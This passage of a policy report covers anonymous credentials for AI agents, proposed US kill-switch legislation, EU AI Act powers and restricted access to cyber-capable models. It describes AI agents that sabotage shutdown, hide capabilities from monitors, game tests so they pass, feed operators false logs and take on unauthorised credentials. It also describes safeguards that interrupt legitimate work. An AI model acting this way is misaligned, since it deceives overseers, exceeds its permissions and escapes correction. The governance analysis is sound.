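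The threshold for referral can be too high as well as too low. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, because it had seen no credible and imminent threat. OpenAI had written its referral criteria itself, and it then rewrote them to be more flexible. Under the new criteria it may report the next attacker, but it will also report more people who were writing fiction or venting.

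Developers also report to governments. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believes were sponsored by a Chinese state agency had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. It banned the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It could do this because all users' instructions, including the hackers', pass through its servers.

Retention periods for these records vary by service and customer. Under terms introduced in 2025, Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for up to five years if they let it train on the chats, and generally for 30 days otherwise. It can keep a chat for two years if its systems flag a breach of the rules.

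A court can override such limits. In May 2025 the US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI had to keep doing so until late September. This is a good reason to monitor without logs where that is enough, since a filter that stores nothing leaves no records for a court to demand.

Some developers now check identity documents. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18. An adult it mistakes for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or an ID to an outside company, and so gives up more privacy than an adult it judges correctly.

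### How anonymous credentials work

Many defences only need to know that a visitor isn't making too many requests. An anonymous credential can prove this without revealing who the visitor is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) starts from Privacy Pass, an internet standard for single-use tokens. For an AI agent it would work like this:

1. The user logs in to the company that runs the agent, which confirms that the user may have, say, 100 tokens an hour.
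2. The user's software picks a random number for each token and disguises it.
3. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. The agent gives a website the number and the signature. The site checks the signature and refuses any number it has seen before.

The disguise relies on remainders. In a toy version, the issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. The user wants a signature on 8 and picks a random number, also 7 by coincidence, as the disguise.

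- The user computes 8 × 7³ = 2,744 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 5.
- The issuer computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and returns the remainder, which is 14.
- The user divides by the disguise: 14 / 7 = 2. This is the signature.
- The website checks that 2³ = 8.

The issuer saw 5 and 14, while the website saw 8 and 2. Any other valid number could also have produced the 5 with a suitable disguise, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed for whom, even if it and the website share their records. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the real scheme adds further protections.

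If an attacker holds 100 single-use tokens and a site detects the attack after the third, the attacker can still use the other 97. The IETF is considering two designs in which one round of issuing would cover many visits.

An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential lets its holder make up to a fixed number of visits to each site, and no one can link the visits. An Anonymous Credit Token contains a hidden balance. At each visit the holder proves that the balance is high enough, and the site deducts a little for normal behaviour or a lot for suspicious behaviour and returns an updated credential. The site can cut the holder off by returning nothing. The balance has to stay hidden because otherwise a site could give one visitor an unusual balance, such as 8,317, and recognise that visitor next time.

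Protecting privacy this way takes some computing power, but not much. In Cloudflare's timings, a server takes about 156 milliseconds to issue and check 1,000 tokens of an efficient single-use kind (99 to issue them and 57 to check them). A single rate-limited credential takes only 1.35 milliseconds to issue, but checking it 1,000 times takes 740 milliseconds.

Who can issue the credentials matters more. In both new designs the issuer and the website must share a secret key, so a credential that Cloudflare issued would work only at sites that use Cloudflare's network. Versions that any site could check are possible, but they are less efficient. If the more efficient kind became normal, sites would learn less about visitors and depend more on their network provider.

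The credential also hides nothing from the company that runs the agent, which knows who the user is and usually sees the whole task. Cloudflare notes that sites may still link visits through IP addresses, cookies, accounts or timing.

### Cloudflare's trilemma and PACT

In April 2026 Cloudflare argued that access to the web can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return with a new account. Logging in through another service makes people accountable but reveals who they are. Being both anonymous and accountable probably requires somebody to set and enforce rules, which brings back a central authority.

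Cloudflare still wants all three, and says it doesn't yet fully know how to build an open system of issuers. It mostly asserts the trilemma without proving it, so a better design may reduce the trade-off.

Two months later it announced such a design, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. TechSpot reports that the group plans to submit PACT for standardisation. Mozilla (2026) describes the current, preliminary design.

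An "Anchor" is an organisation whose customers an attacker can't cheaply imitate, such as a VPN service with paying subscribers. It gives each customer's browser a few anonymous endorsements. A "Moderator" manages rate limits for one or more websites. It accepts an endorsement from any Anchor it trusts and issues a credential with a hidden balance in return. An agent could carry its user's credential, so an agent on someone's home computer could get access even if no company runs it. Alternatively, a company that runs an agent could become an Anchor and vouch for it.

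The Moderator learns that one of its trusted Anchors vouched for the visitor, but not which one. This matters because a list of someone's Anchors could identify them. With 20 possible Anchors there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which in principle is enough to single out one person in a large city.

Hiding the Anchor also forces the Moderator to give every new credential the same starting balance, so it must plan for the weakest Anchor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new credential allows 100 requests. An attacker who needs a million requests must then get 10,000 credentials. If the cheapest trusted Anchor is a $5 subscription, the attack costs $50,000. If the Moderator also accepts a free account that costs an attacker 10 cents to create, the attack costs $1,000. The Moderator can lower the starting balance for everybody or drop the free Anchor, but dropping it shuts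 out people who can't pay.

Mozilla recognises that sites may trust only a few well-known Anchors, which would then become new gatekeepers. It proposes a calculation that shows how much abuse came through each Anchor without identifying anyone, so that new Anchors could earn sites' trust. A large Moderator would also be powerful, because it could cut off a credential at every site it serves. Mozilla answers that each site chooses its Moderator and can change it, but site owners who keep the default settings won't use that choice.

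The day after the announcement, the personal blog rud.is (2026) objected that the web doesn't need another "trust oligopoly". It predicted that attackers would farm tokens from Anchors and that the industry would respond by requiring approved hardware.

That fear has precedent. Google proposed a system in which a device would prove to websites that it was running approved software, and abandoned it in 2023. Apple has used hardware-backed tokens since 2022. Mozilla opposes both because device makers would decide who gets onto the web. Cloudflare says the work should stop unless anyone can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still get access. That's a good test, but so far compliance is voluntary.

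### Proof of personhood and World's AgentKit

Proof of personhood shows that someone is a real human who hasn't already enrolled under another name. World, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues World ID for this purpose. AgentKit extends World ID to AI agents. World announced it on 17 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*. World counted nearly 18 million verified people at the time, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

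A person visits an Orb, a device that scans their irises. They then register the address of a digital wallet in AgentBook, a public program on World's blockchain, as Browserbase explains. When the person's AI agent visits a site that uses AgentKit, it signs a message with that wallet. The site looks up the wallet in AgentBook and receives a "humanId", a code that stands for one person without naming them.

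Exa's *What is AgentKit?* shows how a site can use the code. Exa, a search service for AI systems, offers each verified person 100 free searches a month, shared by all of that person's agents. Someone who runs 1,000 agents therefore gets 100 free searches, not 100,000. Unverified agents can still pay for searches, so Exa doesn't require proof of personhood for access.

The humanId hides Maria's name, but it may work much like the identifier 7F3. Sites look it up from the wallet, and neither Exa nor the email service AgentLair (2026), which published part of its source code, mentions a different humanId for each site. If every site gets the same humanId, sites can combine their records about her. Using a separate wallet for each site wouldn't prevent this, because all of one person's wallets lead to the same humanId. Paying from the wallet could also add a public trail of transactions. The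 shared identifier looks fixable, because World's ordinary login can give each app a different one.

The main objection to World concerns its iris scans. People can't change an iris the way they can a password, and World has offered cryptocurrency to those who enrol, which casts doubt on how freely poorer people consent. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting the data in March 2024. Brazil's data protection authority barred it from paying for scans in January 2025, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. World replies that the Orb deletes its images by default and that several organisations hold separate fragments of the code derived from each iris. But it has to keep something derived from the scan permanently to detect when the same person enrols twice.

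World also controls who counts as verified. Someone who refuses the scan, or lives far from an Orb, can't get the same credential elsewhere. That is tolerable while the credential brings only a few free searches, but World would become a gatekeeper if banks and shops demanded it. Verification also doesn't prove good intentions, since a verified person can run a harmful agent or lend a credential to someone who does.

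### Tracing a harmful agent

Anonymous credentials make it harder to find out who sent a harmful agent. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft written for the IETF, lists what its approach can't support, including allowlists, blocklists and audits of a bot's behaviour. Any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved won't work with this approach.

| Credential | What it hides, and from whom | Who controls issuance | What a site can do about abuse |
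|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens | The user's identity and the link between visits, from sites and the issuer | The issuer, and whoever vouches for users | Refuse a request, though unspent tokens still work |
| PACT (proposed) | The same, and which Anchor vouched, from sites and Moderators | Anchors that Moderators choose to trust | Reduce or withdraw the credential |
| AgentKit | The user's name, from sites | World | Limit or block one person across all their agents |

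An agent might try one stolen password at each of 40 shops. If it had a fixed identifier, the shops could compare logs and see that the same agent made every attempt. If it used anonymous credentials from separate Moderators, each shop would see one failed login and couldn't link it to the others. A Moderator that served all 40 shops could stop the agent by lowering the credential's balance after each failure, but it still wouldn't know whose agent it was.

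Stopping the agent is enough for spam or excessive traffic, but after a theft the victim wants the money back and the police want a suspect. Banks lose little, since their customers have to log in anyway. A shop or forum whose visitors stay anonymous would have to give the time of the attack to the agent's company, which may have logs that connect the visit to a user. Websites would know less about everyone, and the power to identify a particular person would rest with the agent's company and any court that can order it to open its records.

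## Who may quarantine or shut down an agent

A shop that blocks an anonymous attacking agent protects itself, but the agent can move on to another shop. Stopping it everywhere requires acting on its accounts, credentials or model, or on the computers that run the model. Different organisations control each of these.

### Five measures, from mild to severe

| Measure | Who can take it today | Who else loses service |
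|---|---|---|
| Limiting an account | The site or AI developer that runs the account | Anyone who shares the account |
| Revoking a credential | Whoever issued it, or any site that stops accepting it | Other users of the same agent |
| Disabling a capability | The developer of a hosted model, or the company that connects the model to a tool | Everyone who uses that capability |
| Cutting computing power | The cloud provider or data-centre operator | Users of anything else the customer runs there |
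| Shutting down a model | The developer, for copies it controls, and governments indirectly | Every user, and every product built on the model |

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 300,000 use its agent's web browser and 100 use that browser to guess passwords. Suspending the 100 accounts hurts nobody else. Switching off the browser also takes it from 299,900 harmless customers, and shutting down the model cuts off all 999,900.

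The developer can choose the mildest measure only if it knows which 100 accounts to suspend. Suspension also makes sense only if the customers are at fault. If the model itself has begun to act against its instructions, any account could be affected, and the developer may have to disable the capability or the whole model.

Revoking a credential is quick, but the agent may hold others. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, notes that agents have already acquired and used accounts and credentials their operators didn't know about.

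Cloud providers can cut off a customer under their own terms of service. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business suspended Parler, a social network, over violent posts, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore it. Parler was offline for about a month, including for users who had posted nothing violent. A cloud provider could cut off a company that runs AI agents on its servers in much the same way.

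No general US law lets an official order a company to shut down an AI model. The government can still cause a shutdown by other means, as it did in June 2026, when export controls on two Anthropic models led the company to suspend everyone's access to them. Courts can order any of the five measures, but only if somebody sues, as Amazon did over Perplexity's assistant. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.

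### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a dedicated shutdown power, exercised through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through an API or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

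CISA would have to update the definitions, including these thresholds, within 90 days and then every year, taking into account the burden on small businesses, national security and how a company releases its model's weights. The bill sets no lower limit, so the agency could extend the definitions to much smaller companies without a new vote in Congress.

The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. CISA would only have to consider requiring the milder steps of reducing a model's computing power and disabling single capabilities, along with a switch to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency reported that the two milder steps would be mandatory. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

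**Triggers.** The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
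- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the trigger for unintended conduct requires a minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that alters a program's tests so that they pass, when its user wanted it to fix the program, is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill's examples of lost control are much graver, such as a system gaining access to its own weights, but the definition isn't limited to them. In practice, the main restraint would be the rule that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

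The exclusion for testing also creates a gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the law might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, the incident that prompted it, because the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents attacking another company have left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

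To issue an order, the Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. The company carries out the order itself, preserves the model's weights and records, and notifies users where practicable. Officials then check that it has complied, for instance by inspecting its premises. Anadolu Agency notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers.

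An order could also make a company suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaching the law, or merely the company's terms of service. The Secretary would first have to find that a covered incident had occurred. Apart from proportionality, however, nothing requires the suspended user to have been involved in the incident, and the bill gives that user no appeal.

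A company would have 48 hours after receiving an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The model would stay off throughout, because the request wouldn't suspend the order.

The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Appeals courts can generally pause an agency's order while they review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The order has no expiry date, and the bill contains no conditions for lifting it. A company that persuaded neither the Secretary nor the court could lose its product indefinitely.

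After a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher fine would be nearly 15 times the daily income of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but only about 15% of the daily income of one that earns $50 billion. A rich company might prefer to pay, at least for a few days, which is presumably why the bill also lets the attorney general take a company to court.

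Freedom-of-information laws wouldn't apply to the non-public information that companies submit. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but would have no deadline and no duty to publish. Outside researchers might therefore be unable to tell whether the Secretary treats similar incidents alike.

### Competing proposals and the EU's existing powers

| Measure | Who could stop a model or agent | Ground for stopping it | Status in early December 2026 |
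|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, by ordering the company | A covered incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Emergency, as the company judges it | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Each organisation, on its own network | Agent breaks the organisation's limits | Announced in September, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A sponsor is rewriting it |
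| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of the Act, or systemic risk | Law |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave the developer in control of it. On 16 September, the Louisiana Republican asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul of Kentucky did so. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a study committee, which Kennedy refused as a delay. The episode doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

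Kennedy's approach gives the government less power, but it wouldn't help if a company could stop a dangerous model and chose not to.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding, identifying and monitoring the agents on an organisation's network, and for revoking their access. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Other companies would probably follow, since few suppliers want to maintain separate systems for government and other customers.

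This bill would not let anyone in government switch off a private company's agent, but it would still affect who has power, because whoever supplies the inventories and identity checks would see a great deal. The bill's backers include Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor; GoDaddy, which sells domain names; and Infoblox, which sells tools for managing them. Infoblox praised the bill for favouring open standards that build on the domain name system. Open standards make it easier to change suppliers, but these companies also have products to sell.

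WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development. The secretary could act before anybody was hurt, and against a model still in training, which the Kill Switch Act hardly covers. Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

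Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when he would be in the House Democratic leadership and Democrats would control both chambers. But Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that Donald Trump promised before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. By Lau and colleagues' figures, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Moran's co-sponsorship makes an override more plausible than for most Democratic bills, but still unlikely.

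Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can inspect the model first and may discuss remedies with the provider. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because they scale with turnover, they are harder for a very large company to ignore than a fixed fine of $20 million.

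Providers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is urgent, and they can challenge its decision in the EU courts. As under the American bill, a challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the court says so. The procedure suits a model with persistent faults better than an agent that is currently attacking hospitals. It also covers only the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running on American servers for American customers.

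### The case for a clear power

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that public safety shouldn't depend on a company's willingness to act. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that has escaped control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A developer loses income while its model is off, and its customers may sue. An official order would give the developer a reason for the shutdown that it could show customers and shareholders.

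A government may intervene even without a dedicated law. In June the US government used export controls, which Congress didn't design for switching off software inside the country. A specific law could require evidence of an incident, a proportionate response and court review. If officials are going to intervene anyway, those limits would protect developers and users as well as the public.

This is a good argument for having a law but a weaker one for the present bill, because the Kill Switch Act wouldn't repeal any existing power. A Secretary who lost in the D.C. Circuit could still ask the Commerce Department to try export controls.

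### Objections to the kill switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides, since it names the Secretary. It is much less clear about the target, which could be a model, a product, one customer or a "use pattern". It is least clear about the justification, because an unintended goal could be anything from sabotaging a power station to mishandling a refund.

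In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that it is very unlikely the government could use such a law quickly enough to resolve a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. That could leave officials without milder measures to order in an emergency, because if CISA required only the four blunt actions, some companies might never build a way to disable a single capability.

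Thierer also fears that American developers would fall behind, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Reason compares AI to drones, arguing that years of approvals held back American companies while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is imperfect, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. But foreign customers may still prefer a supplier that Washington can't shut down, whatever an American model's safety record.

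Thierer's most serious objection is about abuse. He regards a mandatory switch on any information technology as extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands, and he raises First Amendment concerns about free speech. Reason reports that Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it, partly because critics feared it would threaten speech and create a single point of failure. Many people now get news and advice from AI models, so an official who could shut one down could also silence a source of criticism. A Secretary would still have to find a covered incident and defend the order in court. The broad definition of lost control makes that finding easier, so requiring a minimum level of harm for every trigger would be a useful protection.

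Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, doubts that the power to order a shutdown is needed yet. Giella reports that he told NBC News there are currently no AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and that he would rather see mandatory monitoring. If he is right, a company can always stop its own model, and an official order helps only when the company refuses or hesitates. But if an agent is already running on machines the company doesn't control, an order to the company may achieve little. The Kill Switch Act would therefore be most useful in the fairly narrow set of cases where the company can stop the agent but refuses or hesitates to.

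### Why cutting the electricity is a poor fallback

If nobody can stop the software, a last resort is to cut its electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do that fast enough. They limit their analysis to intermediate dangers, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data centre where several companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

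The developer can't switch the agent off, because its licence gives it no control over the adapted copy or the hardware. The data centre's operator may be unwilling or hard to reach, and a court order would take time. Officials could try to make internet carriers disconnect the building, but they would have to find every connection, and their legal authority to force a disconnection is untested. Cutting the grid supply might not work either, since on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

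The Kill Switch Act would probably miss this agent as well. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from it, and the developer that does earn that much cannot shut down the licensed copy. CISA could require developers to build a remote switch into every copy they license. That would close the gap but also let the developer disable the systems of customers who had paid to run the model themselves. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals settle who should decide but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

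Their analysis covers only the United States and agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They warn that some agents seem able to move to almost any device. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more places could run a copy than could have produced it.

### Rules for only the largest developers

Large companies often gain from regulation because they can spread its cost over more sales. Suppose a shutdown system costs $10 million a year to maintain. That is 2% of revenue for a company whose model brings in $500 million a year, and 0.02% for one whose model brings in $50 billion.

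Under the bill's threshold, a company that earns $400 million pays nothing, which gives the smallest competitors an advantage and puts the pressure on companies just above the line. A company about to cross it might slow its growth or sell itself to a giant for which the cost is trivial. But the sales lost to a single shutdown order would probably matter more than either, and only covered companies face that risk.

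Being covered by the rule could also become a selling point. A bank might admit only agents whose models have a legally required switch, just as sites now favour agents on Cloudflare's list. A small developer exempt from the law would then have to build the switch anyway or lose access to the bank. This is the most plausible way the rule could entrench the largest developers, and it depends on how sites and customers respond to the rule.

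Rules for the largest companies also leave some dangers uncovered. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down. He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be as dangerous. In an August interview reported in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu justified his own bill by pointing to hacks by advanced "closed-weight" models, which a developer can usually switch off. An open-weight model may already be on thousands of private machines, where an order to its developer would not affect it.

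A rule that covered every model would give someone access to every computer that runs one. A narrow rule therefore seems better for the distribution of power, though worse for safety.

### What malware removal shows

American courts have already allowed officials to access private computers, for a much narrower purpose. In early 2021 hackers broke into large numbers of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds of servers still had them in April. A federal court in Houston then authorised the FBI to delete them without asking the owners first. The FBI copied each web shell as evidence, then sent it a command that made the server delete the shell.

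In a later operation, which the Justice Department announced in January 2025, the FBI deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used it to steal information. French police and a private security company had found a way to make the malware delete itself.

Several safeguards limited what the FBI could do:

- **Prior approval.** A judge approved each operation in advance. Since 2016 a federal rule has allowed a single judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts.
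- **A narrow target.** In the Exchange operation the FBI deleted the web shells and nothing else. It didn't repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malware.
- **A time limit.** Search warrants have to be carried out within 14 days, so the FBI had to keep going back to court during the PlugX operation, which took nine warrants.
- **Testing.** The FBI tested the PlugX deletion command and reported that it left the computers' legitimate functions alone.
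- **Notice.** The FBI had to make reasonable efforts to tell the owners, and it contacted many of them through their internet providers.

The safeguards have weaknesses too. Owners can't object before the deletion, so the judge hears only the government's side and depends on its technical claims. An owner who misses the notice may never learn that the FBI accessed their device.

Deleting an AI agent is also harder to justify than deleting a web shell. The owner of the computer may have installed the agent on purpose and rely on it, and its parts, such as a model and a browser, have legitimate uses. A web shell planted by a hacker has no legitimate use, and hardly any owner wants it there. A judge would therefore need to hear from the computer's owner, before the deletion if possible and soon afterwards if not.

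Speed is the other difficulty. Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021, and the FBI got its warrant on 9 April, more than five weeks later. American wiretap law lets officials start listening without a judge's approval in certain emergencies, but they must apply for it within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses.

A shutdown law could work the same way, with an order that took effect at once and lapsed unless a court confirmed it within a few days. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the company has 48 hours to object, and the order stands unless the Secretary or a court overturns it.

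## Who may use the strongest defensive models

A shutdown order takes effect after a model has done harm, but a developer can act earlier by choosing who gets the model. Developers do this mainly with models that are very good at finding flaws in software, so their choices also decide which defenders get the best tools.

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. To repair one, a defender reads the code, spots the mistake, checks that someone could exploit it and writes a patch. An attacker does all of this except write the patch. Even the check is the same, because the most convincing way to show that a flaw is dangerous is to build an attack that uses it.

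Developers can't easily remove a model's harmful security skills without also removing useful ones. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's security skills to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which also makes it useful to programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyse a program without its source code. A hospital could use this to examine a suspicious file, but a thief could also use it to study a product whose maker keeps the code secret.

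Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes software flaws that the company's model Mythos Preview found. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have patched all of these flaws. Anthropic didn't release the model to everyone because a criminal could probably have used it to find the same flaws before they were patched.

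### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners (Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

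Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared it equally. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Groups that maintain open-source software got $4 million in cash. Credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, and they can more readily be used to find flaws than to pay volunteers for the hours they spend repairing them.

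In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

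In August, Anthropic widened access to a newer model, Mythos 5, and set aside another $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since 6 October, security professionals outside the original group have been able to apply for one of the three levels of access described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

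| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in the review |

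These terms are much clearer than the April selection. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent job. An independent researcher can get Defense Access by providing a government ID and possibly a selfie.

Anthropic still decides every case. A rejected applicant can reapply to the company after seven days. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

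Most participants must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. When a company uses a model to find security flaws in its systems, the result is a list of those flaws, and Anthropic could end up holding such lists for many of the world's most important organisations. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, which would reduce the danger.

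### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the aim as making defensive tools as widely available as possible using "clear, objective criteria", chiefly identity checks. OpenAI says these criteria avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access", and that deciding centrally who may defend themselves would be neither practical nor appropriate.

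The claim holds up fairly well at the lower access levels. Anyone who passes the identity check, whether a lone researcher or a bank, gets ordinary models that refuse security work less often. But identity doesn't reveal intent, so the check mostly makes users easier to trace and ban.

At the higher levels OpenAI makes more of the decisions itself. It gave GPT-5.4-Cyber first to "vetted" security vendors, organisations and researchers, and warned that customers whose data it can't retain may face limits. OpenAI didn't say in its April announcement what an applicant must prove to count as vetted. Companies now apply through a scheme called Daybreak, where OpenAI asks for identification and a professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

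OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it classified on 1 September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Roughly, this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step. The public would get Astra with strict filters, a small group of testers would get its advanced security functions, and other defenders would get those functions later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

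In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that seem unrelated to security. OpenAI applies a stricter filter to accounts it considers higher risk.

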